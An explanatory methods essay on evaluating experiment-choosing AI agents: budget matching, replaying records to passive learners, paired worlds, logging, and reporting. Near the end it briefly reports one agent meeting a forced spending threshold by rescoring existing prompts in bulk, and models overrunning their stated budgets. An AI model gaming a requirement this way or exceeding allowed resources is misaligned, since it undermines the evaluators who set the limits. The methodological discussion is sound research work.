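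Suppose there are six candidates and two true causes, an observed row costs 0.1 and an intervention row costs 1, and each test uses 6.6 rows, the benchmark's median. Screening costs 7 and the tests cost 26.4, for a total of 33.4. The same money would buy 334 observed rows or 33 intervention rows, so at these prices, matching by cost instead of by rows would make a passive dataset of observations ten times as large.

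The formula includes σ and δ, so budgets adjust to the difficulty of the world. If the smallest effect is half as large, each test gets four times as many rows. Budgets of "equal size" in different worlds therefore give roughly equal power, even when the numbers of rows differ.

By default, an agent gets five times B_test. The benchmark's fixed expert design succeeded in 299 of 300 trials at that budget, but in only 60 of 300 at B_test. Adequate power for each test is therefore not enough for a complete answer. If there are four true causes and each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting one, the chance of detecting all four is only 41 percent.

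The approximation behind the formula also assumes large samples. With about seven rows per test and a correction for six tests, a difference has to reach four or five standard errors, instead of about two, to count as significant. Because the fixed design tests every candidate, it may also run more tests than the formula accounts for. An evaluator who matches datasets by power should therefore calculate the power for the whole answer, preferably by simulation.

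#### A budget 125 times larger

Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the success rate of an agent without analysis tools from 17 to 78 percent. The agent ran no controlled experiments at all below the largest budget, and even there it ran one in only 15 percent of its attempts. With more money it tested more candidates, but not in a better way. The share of errors that came from never testing a variable fell from 90 percent to zero, while the share from testing without controls rose from 6 to 81 percent. (Only 16 errors remained to classify at the largest budget.)

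A large budget can therefore hide poor choices from anyone who looks only at the final score. A dataset 125 times as large has standard errors about 11 times smaller, but the bias from uncontrolled experiments remains. That bias matters more in worlds with indirect effects. Across all the runs that compared different causal structures, uncontrolled tests accounted for 44 percent of errors in those worlds but only 1 percent in worlds without indirect effects. Equal numbers of controlled and uncontrolled rows may thus provide nearly equal information when there are no indirect effects, but very different amounts when there are.

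With four basic statistical tools, the agent did better at the smallest budget than it had without them at the largest, because the tools let it learn from observations instead of interventions, which used more of the budget. Observations had used the same amount of budget without the tools, but the agent had made little use of the information in them.

How an agent divides its budget also affects how much it learns. When Liu and colleagues limited the number of rows an agent could buy at once, the success rate rose from 21 to 64 percent, and the share of attempts with at least one controlled experiment rose from 22 to 73 percent. The best limit was 7 rows, close to the 6.6 needed for an adequately powered test.

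## Giving both arms the same data

Two datasets with the same number of bits can still help answer different questions. An evaluator can rule this out by giving one learner the experiments that another chose, along with their results. Both arms then have the same data, so the number of experiments, their cost and their information content are equal, and the arms differ only in who chose the experiments.

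Giving both arms the same data is the strictest match. It shows whether the learner that chose the experiments learns more from them than one that only receives the data. It can't show whether the agent chose well, because a good or bad choice of experiments affects both arms.

### How to replay a run

1. Let the agent choose its experiments, and record every setting and result in order.
2. Show the record to a second learner, one result at a time, without the agent's reasoning.
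3. Stop where the agent stopped, and give both learners the same final test.

In the threshold search, a second learner that replays the first learner's seven bisections ends up with the same interval of width 1/128, because the interval depends only on the settings and the answers. Given the same data, an ideal reasoner never gains from having made the choices itself, but a real learner might.

An agent's experiments may suit its own hypotheses better than those of a second learner given the same data. Suppose a machine switches on when certain objects are placed on it. An agent that suspects objects 1 and 2 will mostly test those, so a second learner that suspects objects 3 and 4 gets few results relevant to its hypothesis. The record also ends when the agent is satisfied, even if the second learner is still uncertain.

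The chooser may also have thought harder, because picking a good experiment requires working out what each hypothesis predicts. This work helps it draw a conclusion later, but a learner that only receives results can skip it. Finally, acting may itself help, for example if people pay more attention to events they feel they control.

### Children who predict and children who watch

The most careful replay study with people isolates the effect of acting. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) taught 95 children aged five to seven that the amount of water a submerged object displaces depends on its size. Most children this age think its material or weight matters. In each trial, a child saw two spheres and then found out which one displaced more water. The 49 active children first predicted the result. The 46 passive children saw a prediction that supposedly came from another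 child, and pressed the same button to confirm it.

No child chose the spheres, and every child saw the same pairs in the same order. The active children's data therefore couldn't suit their hypotheses any better than the passive children's data did. But the predictions could still cause an unfair difference. A child who believes that heavy spheres displace more water might be confused by a partner who keeps betting on size. Brod and colleagues therefore matched the predictions to each passive child's own beliefs:

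1. The child answered eight questions before the lesson. From the answers, a program estimated how strongly the child believed in size, weight or material, or was just guessing.
2. The program assigned the child to the closest of six typical sets of beliefs.
3. An ideal reasoner started from those beliefs and updated them by Bayes' rule after every trial. The child saw this reasoner's predictions.

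On average, 94.6 percent of these predictions were the same as those of an ideal reasoner fitted to the individual child. They probably agreed less often with what the child would actually have predicted, because the ideal reasoner correctly predicted only 80.4 percent of the active children's answers. It missed the rest mostly because children learned a little more slowly than it did and sometimes went back to an old theory. So about one in five of the predictions a passive child saw may have been ones that child would not have made.

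| Share of points earned | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| After the lesson | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Transfer to new objects and tasks | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The active children did better on both later tests, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Brod and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. They had registered this choice in advance, but with an ordinary two-tailed test the p-value for the transfer score would rise from 0.04 to 0.08. Scores after the lesson were also close to the maximum, which makes differences hard to detect. The active group started 4 points ahead and improved by 46 points, compared with 40 for the passive group, but that difference in improvement isn't statistically significant (p = 0.41).

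The active children also felt more in control than the passive group (an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7), although they controlled only their predictions. Children who felt more in control scored higher right after the lesson, but not clearly higher on the transfer test. Brod and colleagues think this feeling may explain part of the benefit.

A study of toddlers found the opposite. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, Ackermann, Lo and colleagues (2020) let one child of each pair, the active child, tap one of two unfamiliar objects to hear its name. The other, passive child saw the same choices with the same names and timing. After four choices, both children heard the names again and had to tap the matching objects. Among 130 German-speaking children aged about two to four, the passive children did better at picking between two objects. They were right about 79 percent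 of the time, compared with 74 percent for the active children, according to estimates from the fitted statistical model. A smaller experiment with 32 Malay-speaking children also favoured the passive group.

The toddlers appeared to learn more words when another child did the choosing. In the German-speaking groups, however, active and passive children did equally well when they had to pick from four objects. In the Malay-speaking group, camera recordings of where the children looked during the two-object test showed no clear difference between active and passive children. Ackermann and colleagues therefore suspect that the active children knew the words just as well but had got used to tapping whichever object they liked.

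An AI agent could have a similar problem if it must switch to writing down a law after a long run of sending commands to a simulator. An evaluator can reduce this risk by letting both arms practise the format of the final test.

### Adults and language models with the same machine

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people full control over their experiments. Certain objects, called nexioms, switched on an online machine. One nexiom on the machine was enough under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule required every nexiom. People could test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked, and then had to identify the nexioms and the rule.

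The "all" rule is harder to discover. With four objects and two rules, there are 30 possible answers, excluding the case with no nexioms. Suppose two of the objects are nexioms. Under the "any" rule, testing one of them alone switches the machine on, which leaves 9 of the 30 answers. Under the "all" rule, no single object switches the machine on, so the first test of a single object leaves 21. People ran 9.6 tests on average under the "all" rule and 6.4 under the "any" rule.

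The study had 306 adults in three equal groups. People in the first group chose their own tests. In the second group, each person watched the tests and results of a partner from the first. People in the third group proposed their own tests but received the results of a partner's tests. The table shows the scores under the "all" rule for 51 people from each group.

| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Identified the right rule |
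|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched a partner's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but got a partner's results | 12% | 57% |

Choosing helped people, at least in identifying the objects. The 24-point gap between choosers and observers is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the groups as independent. The 13-point gap for the rule is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Under the "any" rule, scores were generally higher in all three groups, and the choosers again did best.

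The study doesn't show why observers did worse. They may have had other hypotheses in mind, thought less between tests or needed more tests than their partner. The third group's low score shows that planning tests doesn't help much without seeing the results of those tests. It isn't evidence that planning is harmful, because anyone who mistook a partner's result for that of their own test would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

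Samiei and colleagues also ran six language models on 24 trials per rule. None of the six is among the strongest available now. The next table shows how often each model identified both the objects and the rule.

| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
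| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Samiei and colleagues write that the models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but they report only runs in which the models chose, so there is no passive score for comparison. GPT-5 clearly explored and reasoned well enough to find most of the answers, but it might have done equally well, or better, with another model's tests.

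### Replaying a run to a copy of the same model

Brod and colleagues say that the ideal passive condition would show people the actions they would have taken themselves. Researchers can only approximate this with people, but an evaluator testing a language model can start a fresh copy with no memory of the run and give it the record of what the original did.

Several versions of this replay help separate the possible reasons for a gap. Suppose the original agent finds the right law in 70 percent of its runs, and fresh copies score as follows.

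| What the fresh copy receives | Right law |
|---|---|
| Experiments and results only, all at once | 55% |
| The same results one at a time, with as many tokens for reasoning after each as the original used | 63% |
| The full transcript, including the original's reasoning | 70% |

In this example, thinking between results accounts for 8 of the 15 points. The other 7 depend on the hypotheses that the original chose its experiments to test. A copy without those hypotheses makes less use of the results.

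There should be no gap once the copy has the full transcript, because a language model whose weights stay fixed during a run carries nothing from one step to the next except the text and files it can read. A copy with all of these and the same settings is in the same position as the original. Any remaining gap would be due to chance or to something missing from the transcript, such as reasoning that the developer hides or deletes. A child might benefit from acting itself, but such a model can't, unless the benefit comes from text that tells it the choices were its own.

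### Errors that the record never corrects

Replay caused a much larger gap in an earlier kind of AI system. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) took its design from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Held and Hein. Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement that produced it, and only that animal learned to see properly.

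Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the animals with two neural networks learning to play Atari games. The active network played, and both networks trained on the same data from its games, in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights. When the passive network then played for itself, it generally did much worse than the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues found this across 57 games and with several types of agent.

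Their explanation is that the data correct the active network's errors but not the passive network's. Each network estimates how many points each action will bring and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that in some situation action A is worth 10 points and action B is worth 4. The active network estimates 10 for A and 3 for B, so it nearly always takes A, and the data contain hundreds of examples of A but hardly any of B. The passive network estimates 10 for A and 12 for B, and the data have too few examples of B to correct the 12. When the passive network plays, it takes B and gets 4 points. If it had been playing all along, it would have tried B early and corrected its estimate.

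In the games, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of situations on average, even after 100 million steps of training. Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the set-up to find the cause:

- These networks learn partly from their own estimates of future points, so an error can feed on itself. When the passive network used the active network's estimates for this purpose, it no longer overestimated actions more than the active network did, but the gap in performance shrank only slightly. Feedback from its own estimates therefore makes the problem worse but isn't the main cause.
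- When the active network took random actions more often, the passive network came closer to its performance. Random interference from the game itself had no such effect, presumably because it didn't add examples of untried actions.
- Giving the passive network a larger store of past games to train on helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline.

In one test, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained active network, which then stopped learning and kept playing to produce data for the copy. The copy soon got worse in all but the easiest games. Training on common actions also shifts the estimates for rare ones, because the same weights produce both, and the data contained too few examples of rare actions to correct those estimates.

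A language model that reads a record of experiments doesn't retrain its weights, so it shouldn't deteriorate in this way. It can also allow for settings that nobody tested. But it may start with a wrong hypothesis that the chooser never had, and the record may then contain no experiment that refutes it. An evaluator can check for this by asking the passive learner which hypotheses it still considers possible, then seeing whether any recorded experiment could have ruled them out.

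### Experiments chosen for a different kind of learner

One kind of learner can also choose data for another kind. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent chooses experiments that distinguish between explicit rate laws, and it learns clearly more from them than from random ones. But a language model predicted reaction rates slightly better from experiments it had chosen itself than from those the agent had chosen.

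Murphy's explanation is that experiments that distinguish between explicit laws may not be the best examples for a model that predicts directly from the data. For instance, an experiment at an extreme concentration may rule out a rival law but give a model that predicts from similar cases little guidance about ordinary concentrations.

The language model's advantage probably comes from the experiments themselves. In both conditions, it predicts from a prompt that contains the data and the new settings, so any reasoning it did while choosing experiments probably contributed little. But the comparison swaps the data in only one direction. A full swap would also fit the agent's rate laws to the language model's experiments. If the agent also did better with its own data, each set would suit the system that chose it, but if it did better with the language model's data, the language model would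 have chosen better experiments for both.

The program that chooses the experiments doesn't always have the lowest error on the resulting data. For simulated nerve cells, Murphy replayed recorded experiments to four versions of the agent's inference program, one of which had chosen the experiments. All four used the same candidate models. Two of the other versions had about 10 percent less error than the one that chose the experiments, although this difference could be due to chance. The fourth ignored the random behaviour inside the cell and had about three times the error of the version that chose the experiments. Since the data were identical, these differences are due to inference.

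### Testing every learner on every dataset

If the value of a dataset depends on who uses it, a single fixed learner can't show which agent chooses better in general. In a full exchange, the evaluator tests every learner on every dataset instead. Suppose agents A and B each choose 20 experiments in the same worlds, and the evaluator adds a random dataset of the same size. Fresh copies of both agents then draw conclusions from each of the three datasets, with the following success rates.

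| Data | Learner A | Learner B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Chosen by B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Random | 45% | 40% | 42.5% |

An evaluator who used only learner A would conclude that A chooses much better experiments than B (80 against 60 percent), while one who used only learner B would conclude that B chooses better ones (60 against 50). The effect was milder for the hand-offs in the number-guessing game of Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, where changing who used the record changed only the size of the better gatherer's advantage.

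The exchange allows three calculations from the four scores on chosen data:

difference due to the data = average with A's data − average with B's data = 65 − 60 = 5 points

difference due to the learner = learner A's average − learner B's average = 70 − 55 = 15 points

own-data advantage = average on own data − average on the other's data = 70 − 55 = 15 points

In an ordinary benchmark, each agent uses only its own data, so A would score 80 and B would score 60. The gap of 20 points is the sum of the first two differences. On average, only a quarter of A's lead comes from better experiments. The own-data advantage raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap. It does matter when a laboratory wants to use one agent to gather data and another to analyse them. In this example, the success rate would fall to 50 or 60 percent, depending on which agent did which job.

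An agent should work from replayed data even when it chose the data itself. Otherwise, its score on that data would include the benefit of reasoning while choosing experiments, and the advantage of using its own data would look too large. The evaluator can report the original runs separately.

The exchange needs many more conclusions but few extra experiments. With five agents, each world has 5 learners and 7 datasets: one from each agent, one random and one expert. Across 30 worlds, that makes 210 sets of experiments and 1,050 conclusions. In a real laboratory, the replays would add only computing costs.

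Replaying ten recorded runs to five learners gives 50 scores, but only ten independent samples of how well the agent chooses. If the agent happens to pick a very informative experiment early in one run, all five learners benefit, so treating their scores as independent can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The evaluator should therefore group the scores by run when calculating the uncertainty in a difference between datasets.

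## Running the comparison and reporting it

Evaluators can replay an agent's experiments, or exchange datasets between agents, only if they recorded every setting and result as the experiments ran. If they also record prices and token counts, they can apply every other matching rule to a single set of runs.

### Before the first run

The evaluator starts by writing the question in one sentence, because the question determines the matching rule. For example, a laboratory that also pays for the model should match by total cost instead of experimental cost alone. The evaluator should then write a plan that specifies the learner, the passive arm, the worlds, the score, the budget, and how to treat runs that fail or stop early. The evaluator dates the plan before starting any run that counts toward the results.

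When a plan has to change, a dated log shows whether the results could have prompted the change. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tests whether coding agents do better when they receive messages showing how many tokens they have left. Its timestamped protocol has four logged amendments. One reduced the test feedback that agents receive, because they had solved 26 of 27 pilot runs, which left almost no room for a budget message to help. Another moved the main test to a new pool of tasks when there was no money for the planned cloud-hosted model. That amendment is dated before the first run on the new tasks, so their results can't have influenced it.

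### Logging experiments and model calls

The log needs a line for each experiment, with its arm, world, seed, round, settings, result, price, and times of request and reply. It also needs a line for each model call, with the tokens read and written, the price, and the date.

The agent shouldn't keep this log itself. In Wen and Liu's benchmark, a separate lab service records every order in a ledger that the agent can't edit, and the discovery score comes from that ledger. A rejected order uses none of the experimental budget, but it still uses some of the agent's tokens, so the log should include rejections too.

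The plan should also specify what the agent knows about its budget. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for AI agents that do AI research, each call returns the amount of budget it used, and the agent can check its balance at any time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, recommends telling agents the budget and the scoring rule, because someone who expects to have a week will plan differently from someone who has a day.

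### The same worlds and seeds

Both arms should run in the same worlds, with the same starting data and the same final test. Some worlds are much harder than others, and pairing removes most of that variation from the comparison. If scores vary between worlds with standard deviation σ in each arm, and ρ is the correlation between the two arms' scores in the same world, then with W worlds

standard error of the difference = σ·√(2(1 − ρ)/W).

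With 30 worlds, σ = 20 points and ρ = 0.8, the standard error is 2.3 points. If each arm had its own 30 worlds, ρ would be 0 and the standard error would be 5.2 points. The evaluator would then need 150 worlds per arm to bring it down to 2.3 points.

Pairing, or testing both conditions on the same tasks, can decide whether a result is convincing. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, built worlds in which an agent has up to 15 experiments to find out why a production system is failing and recommend a repair. The agents normally see only their latest result and their own notes. When given the full history, GPT-6 Astra raised its success rate on the same 54 worlds from 41 to 56 percent (p = 0.02). The paired test counts only the worlds where the outcome changed, and nine gains and one loss would give that p-value. If the same two percentages came from separate sets of 54 worlds,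 the p-value would be about 0.12.

Pairing doesn't remove random variation between runs. In three runs with the same set-up, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 43, 22 and 31 percent of the same worlds. Evaluators should therefore run each arm several times per world, average each arm's results within each world, and then compare the arms across worlds.

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and the report should list which choices it fixes. In Murphy's enzyme worlds, changing the seed changes the agent's search and the conditions in the final test, but not the noise at a given setting.

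### A passive curve that goes far enough

The passive arm needs far more data points than the number of experiments the agent runs. The evaluator can then plot the passive arm's score against the amount of data and use that one curve to compare the arms under every matching rule. The curve should extend to at least the largest amount of data that any rule requires, and preferably to twice that.

Random data is easy to test at several budgets. The evaluator might draw 250 random experiments in each world, then give fresh copies of the learner the first 10, the first 25, the first 50 and so on. Repeating this with several random draws reduces the effect of a lucky draw. An expert design usually has to be remade for each budget, because the first 25 points of a grid meant for 250 may all lie in one corner.

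Plotting the agent's score against budget requires separate runs at each budget. METR points out that scores taken partway through a long run match scores from shorter runs only if the agent's choices don't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent with 100 experiments may spend the first 25 exploring widely, and so score worse at that point than if it had been given only 25. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* avoids this problem by planning three separate campaigns at each of its nine budgets.

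### An invented example with 25 experiments

Suppose an agent runs 25 experiments one at a time. Each experiment costs $10, each round costs $30 to set up, and the model calls used to choose the experiments cost $250 in total. The final analysis costs the same in both arms, so we can leave it out.

experiments and setup: 25 × $10 + 25 × $30 = $1,000

with model calls: $1,000 + $250 = $1,250

The random experiments are all run in one round, so n of them cost $30 + $10n. Suppose the error with random data is 11/n and the agent's error is 0.10. Random data then match the agent's error at 110 experiments.

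| Matching rule | Passive experiments | Error with random data | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 25 | 0.44 | Agent |
| Experimental cost ($1,000) | 97 | 0.113 | Agent |
| Total cost ($1,250) | 122 | 0.090 | Random data |

The agent wins under the first two rules and loses under the third. All three results are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other two. The agent is good at picking experiments, since it needs 25 where random choice needs 110, a speed-up factor of 25/110, or 0.23 (lower is better). Whether it saves money depends on who pays for the model. The 110 random experiments cost $1,130. On a cost-reduction curve, the agent saves 12 percent of that without the model calls and costs 11 percent more with them.

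### Break-even prices

A break-even price shows how far the result is from changing. If the agent runs n experiments in R rounds, and m passive experiments in one round reach the same error, the agent can spend at most this much on model calls before it becomes the more expensive option:

break-even for model calls = (m − n)·c − (R − 1)·s,

where c is the price of an experiment and s is the setup price. The first term is what the agent saves by running fewer experiments, and the second is what it pays for extra rounds. In the example, this gives 85 × $10 − 24 × $30 = $130 for all model calls, or $5.20 per experiment. The actual calls cost $250, so the agent would win on total cost if their price halved.

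The other two prices have break-even points too, with everything else held constant.

| Price | In the example | Break-even | Agent is cheaper if the price is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All model calls | $250 | $130 | lower |
| Setup of one round | $30 | $25 | lower |
| One experiment | $10 | $11.41 | higher |

All these prices depend on the estimate of 110, and raising or lowering it by one experiment moves the break-even for model calls by $10. Suppose the uncertainty interval runs from 95 to 130. At 95 the break-even is −$20, so the agent loses even if its model calls are free. At 130 it is $330, and the agent wins at current prices. The evaluator could then be confident only that the agent wins on number of experiments.

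The number of rounds matters even more. If the agent reached the same error in five rounds of five experiments, the break-even spending on model calls would rise from $130 to $730.

The same method can compare two agents. Wen and Liu report that GPT-5.6 Luna passed 5 of its 18 trials with $6.91 of model calls in total, while GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of 18 with $190.22. Counting only model calls, a pass costs $1.38 with Luna and $14.63 with Astra. But experiments also cost money, including those in failed trials. If the experiments in one trial cost E, the cost per pass is (6.91 + 18E)/5 for Luna and (190.22 + 18E)/13 for Astra. Astra is cheaper per pass when E is above about $6, which would be true in almost any real laboratory because a trial includes between 30 and 384 measurements.

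### Results under more than one rule

Researchers who log everything can report results under several budget-matching rules with little extra work. The main result should use the rule specified in the plan, with results under the other rules reported alongside it.

Without a full log, readers can't work out how the methods would compare if a different budget were matched. *ConfAL-WM* (2026) compares chosen and random training data for a model that predicts the results of actions. It uses 10, 20 and 40 percent of a pool and gives every dataset the same number of training updates. The advantage of chosen data is clearest at 10 percent. The reported training times exclude the computation for choosing the data, so readers can't tell whether the advantage would remain if total compute were matched.

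A single budget rule can still leave open how each arm spends its budget. In *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each arm may use training tasks 20 times in total. The active arm picks 10 tasks and uses each twice. On a general-knowledge test, the random arm scored 76.9 percent with 20 tasks used once and 76.4 percent with 10 tasks used twice, so the comparison on that test doesn't depend on how the random arm splits its budget.

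### Agents that stop early

An agent may stop before its budget runs out. The evaluator then has to decide whether the comparison arm gets as many experiments as the agent was allowed or only as many as it ran. Suppose another agent in the invented example may run 25 experiments but stops after 10, with an error of 0.80. Random selection gives an error of 1.10 after 10 experiments and 0.44 after 25. The agent beats random selection at 10 experiments because it chose good ones, but it loses to 25 random experiments because it stopped too soon.

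Matching by spending is the better test of how well an agent chooses experiments, and it suits a laboratory that can use leftover money for something else. Matching by allowance tests the whole agent, including its decision to stop, and suits a laboratory that has already paid for the instrument time. A report should give both results, along with the average number of experiments used.

Agents often leave part of their budget unused. Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a prompt for a poem-writing model and could spend a budget on scores from a hidden judge. With a larger budget it requested more scores but used a smaller share of the budget. When told that the final test would unlock only after it had spent 95 percent of the budget, it spent nearly everything, but much of the extra spending went on rescoring existing prompts in large batches. Handing the work to a fresh copy of the agent whenever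 the current one tried to submit worked better, and combining this with advice on how to approach the task roughly doubled the score. Forcing an agent to use its whole budget is therefore a poor way to equalise the arms. Even when the arms have the same allowance, the software around a model can account for much of the result.

A larger budget may also have almost no effect. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), some questions require a research tool that uses many budget units. GPT-5.4 used the tool on none of 115 questions when its budget was too small to cover it, and on only 1 and 3 questions in the two cases where the budget was large enough. On a set of easier questions with a budget of 90 units, Claude Sonnet and Gemini used an average of 122 and 116 units, so an evaluator can't assume that a model will stay within its budget.

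Stopping early can also be sensible. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a rule that ends a run as soon as the model predicts it can't finish the task. The rule saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An evaluation that matches only the budget each method is allowed, without accounting for how much it uses, doesn't reflect those savings.

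If agents stop at different points in different worlds, the passive arm can get either the agent's exact number of experiments in each world or the agent's average number in every world. Matching the exact number isolates the choice of experiments. Using the average also credits the agent for running more experiments where the problem is harder. Wen and Liu avoid the issue by fixing the number of rounds and the batch size, and agents completed every round in all 180 trials. However, this design can't test whether an agent stops at the right time.

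### Runs that disappear from one arm

Failed runs tend to come from hard worlds, so leaving them out of one arm makes that arm look better. Suppose both arms have an error of 0.1 in 20 easy worlds and 0.5 in 10 hard ones, but the agent crashes in 8 of the hard worlds. The passive arm's average error is 0.23. If the evaluator drops the crashed runs, the agent's average is 0.14, although it did no better than the passive arm in any world.

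Dropping those 8 worlds from both arms gives a tie at 0.14, which is fairer but hides the crashes. Murphy faced a similar choice when comparing the Model Discovery Agent with LLM-AutoSciLab and two other methods. LLM-AutoSciLab produced a usable law at every budget in only 115 of the 171 combinations of world and seed. Murphy plotted prediction error for all four methods on just those 115, which kept the comparison paired. But this also excluded combinations from the results at 25 experiments if LLM-AutoSciLab had failed on them at 5, and three of the 57 worlds dropped out entirely.

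On the remaining combinations, the Model Discovery Agent's error at 25 experiments was about 1/285 of LLM-AutoSciLab's. This ratio covers only cases where LLM-AutoSciLab worked, which may be easier than the rest. Murphy also reports how often each method passed the benchmark's accuracy threshold across all 171 combinations, counting invalid laws as failures. The Model Discovery Agent passed on 78 percent and LLM-AutoSciLab on 16 percent. The two results together are much more convincing than the error ratio alone, because the pass rates don't depend on which runs were usable.

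Readers can spot this problem by comparing the number of runs behind each average. If an agent fails, its run should stay in the comparison and receive either the worst score or the score of a default answer. If a server fails, the evaluator can repeat the run with the same seed if the plan allows it and the rule applies to both arms.

### A rule chosen after the results

In the invented example, the agent wins if you match budgets by experimental cost and loses if you add the model calls, so someone could get either result with a rule that sounds reasonable. Three matching rules and three budgets give nine possible comparisons. If the arms were equal and the comparisons independent, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one favoured the agent at the 5 percent level. Comparisons on the same runs overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

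The conclusion can depend as much on which resource the budget limits as on the size of the budget. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues normally gave agents four turns to answer causal questions. When they limited the number of data rows instead, one type of agent that writes its own analysis code improved with 8 of 9 models, by 7.3 points on average, a more consistent gain than the other types showed. Liu and colleagues tested three prompts with and without a tight limit on how many rows an agent could buy at once. The prompts' results differed widely without the limit but were indistinguishable with it. A researcher who chose the limit after seeing these results could have claimed either that prompts matter a great deal or that they don't matter at all, but Liu and colleagues had registered both conditions in advance.

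It is hard to prove from a paper alone that the budget-matching rule was chosen after the results were seen. Warning signs include a rule that doesn't fit the stated question, a single unusual budget, and costs that appear for only one arm. The best protection is a dated plan that states the rule before the comparison is run.

### Averages that hide reversals

The figure of 110 random experiments in the invented example could be an average over 30 worlds, with random data matching the agent after 50 experiments in 20 of the worlds and after 230 in the other 10. In the first group, random data cost $530, while the agent costs at least $1,000 even if its model calls are free. In the second, random data cost $2,330 and the agent costs $1,250. A laboratory that can tell the two kinds of problem apart should use the agent only for the second.

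Published results contain similar differences. *AgentSSL* (2026) compares ways to choose which examples to label when the goal is to pick the best of several trained models. Random labelling did best on average in one of the three groups of tasks. In *ACED*, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired about 44 percent of the systems and Claude Opus 5.5 about 36 percent. Roughly 70 percent of that lead came from one of the nine types of fault, where the repair depends on combining two controls. Sol repaired 50 percent of the systems with that fault and Opus 3 percent. Opus did better on three other types, by 2 to 8 points, but these differences could be due to chance because Sol's results cover only six systems of each type.

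The choice of average can also change which method wins. Suppose an agent has errors of 0.01 and 1.0 in two worlds, while random data give 0.2 in both. The agent's arithmetic mean error is higher (0.505 against 0.2), but its geometric mean error is lower (0.1 against 0.2). Murphy uses the geometric mean across worlds, which suits errors that vary by factors of ten but gives less weight to a single very bad result.

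A plot with one point per world shows such reversals. If there are too many worlds to plot, the report can state how many worlds each arm won and give results for groups of worlds that the plan defined in advance.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- Does the same learner analyse both datasets, with the same tools and instructions?
- How strong is the passive arm? In *ACED*, GPT-6 Astra's repair rate of 53 percent looks excellent beside 13 percent for random choices, but a simple script reached about 51 percent.
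- Which quantity did the researchers hold equal, and does it fit their question?
- Did they choose the rule, the budget and the score before the runs, and is there a dated plan?
- How many experiments, rounds, dollars and tokens did each arm actually use, and did the agent leave any budget unspent?
- Does the passive curve reach the agent's score? If it stops earlier, the paper can give only a minimum for the number of experiments saved.
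- Did both arms run in the same worlds, and does every average include the same number of runs?
- In how many worlds did each arm win, and how much did results vary between repeated runs?
- Which price would have to change, and by how much, to reverse the result?
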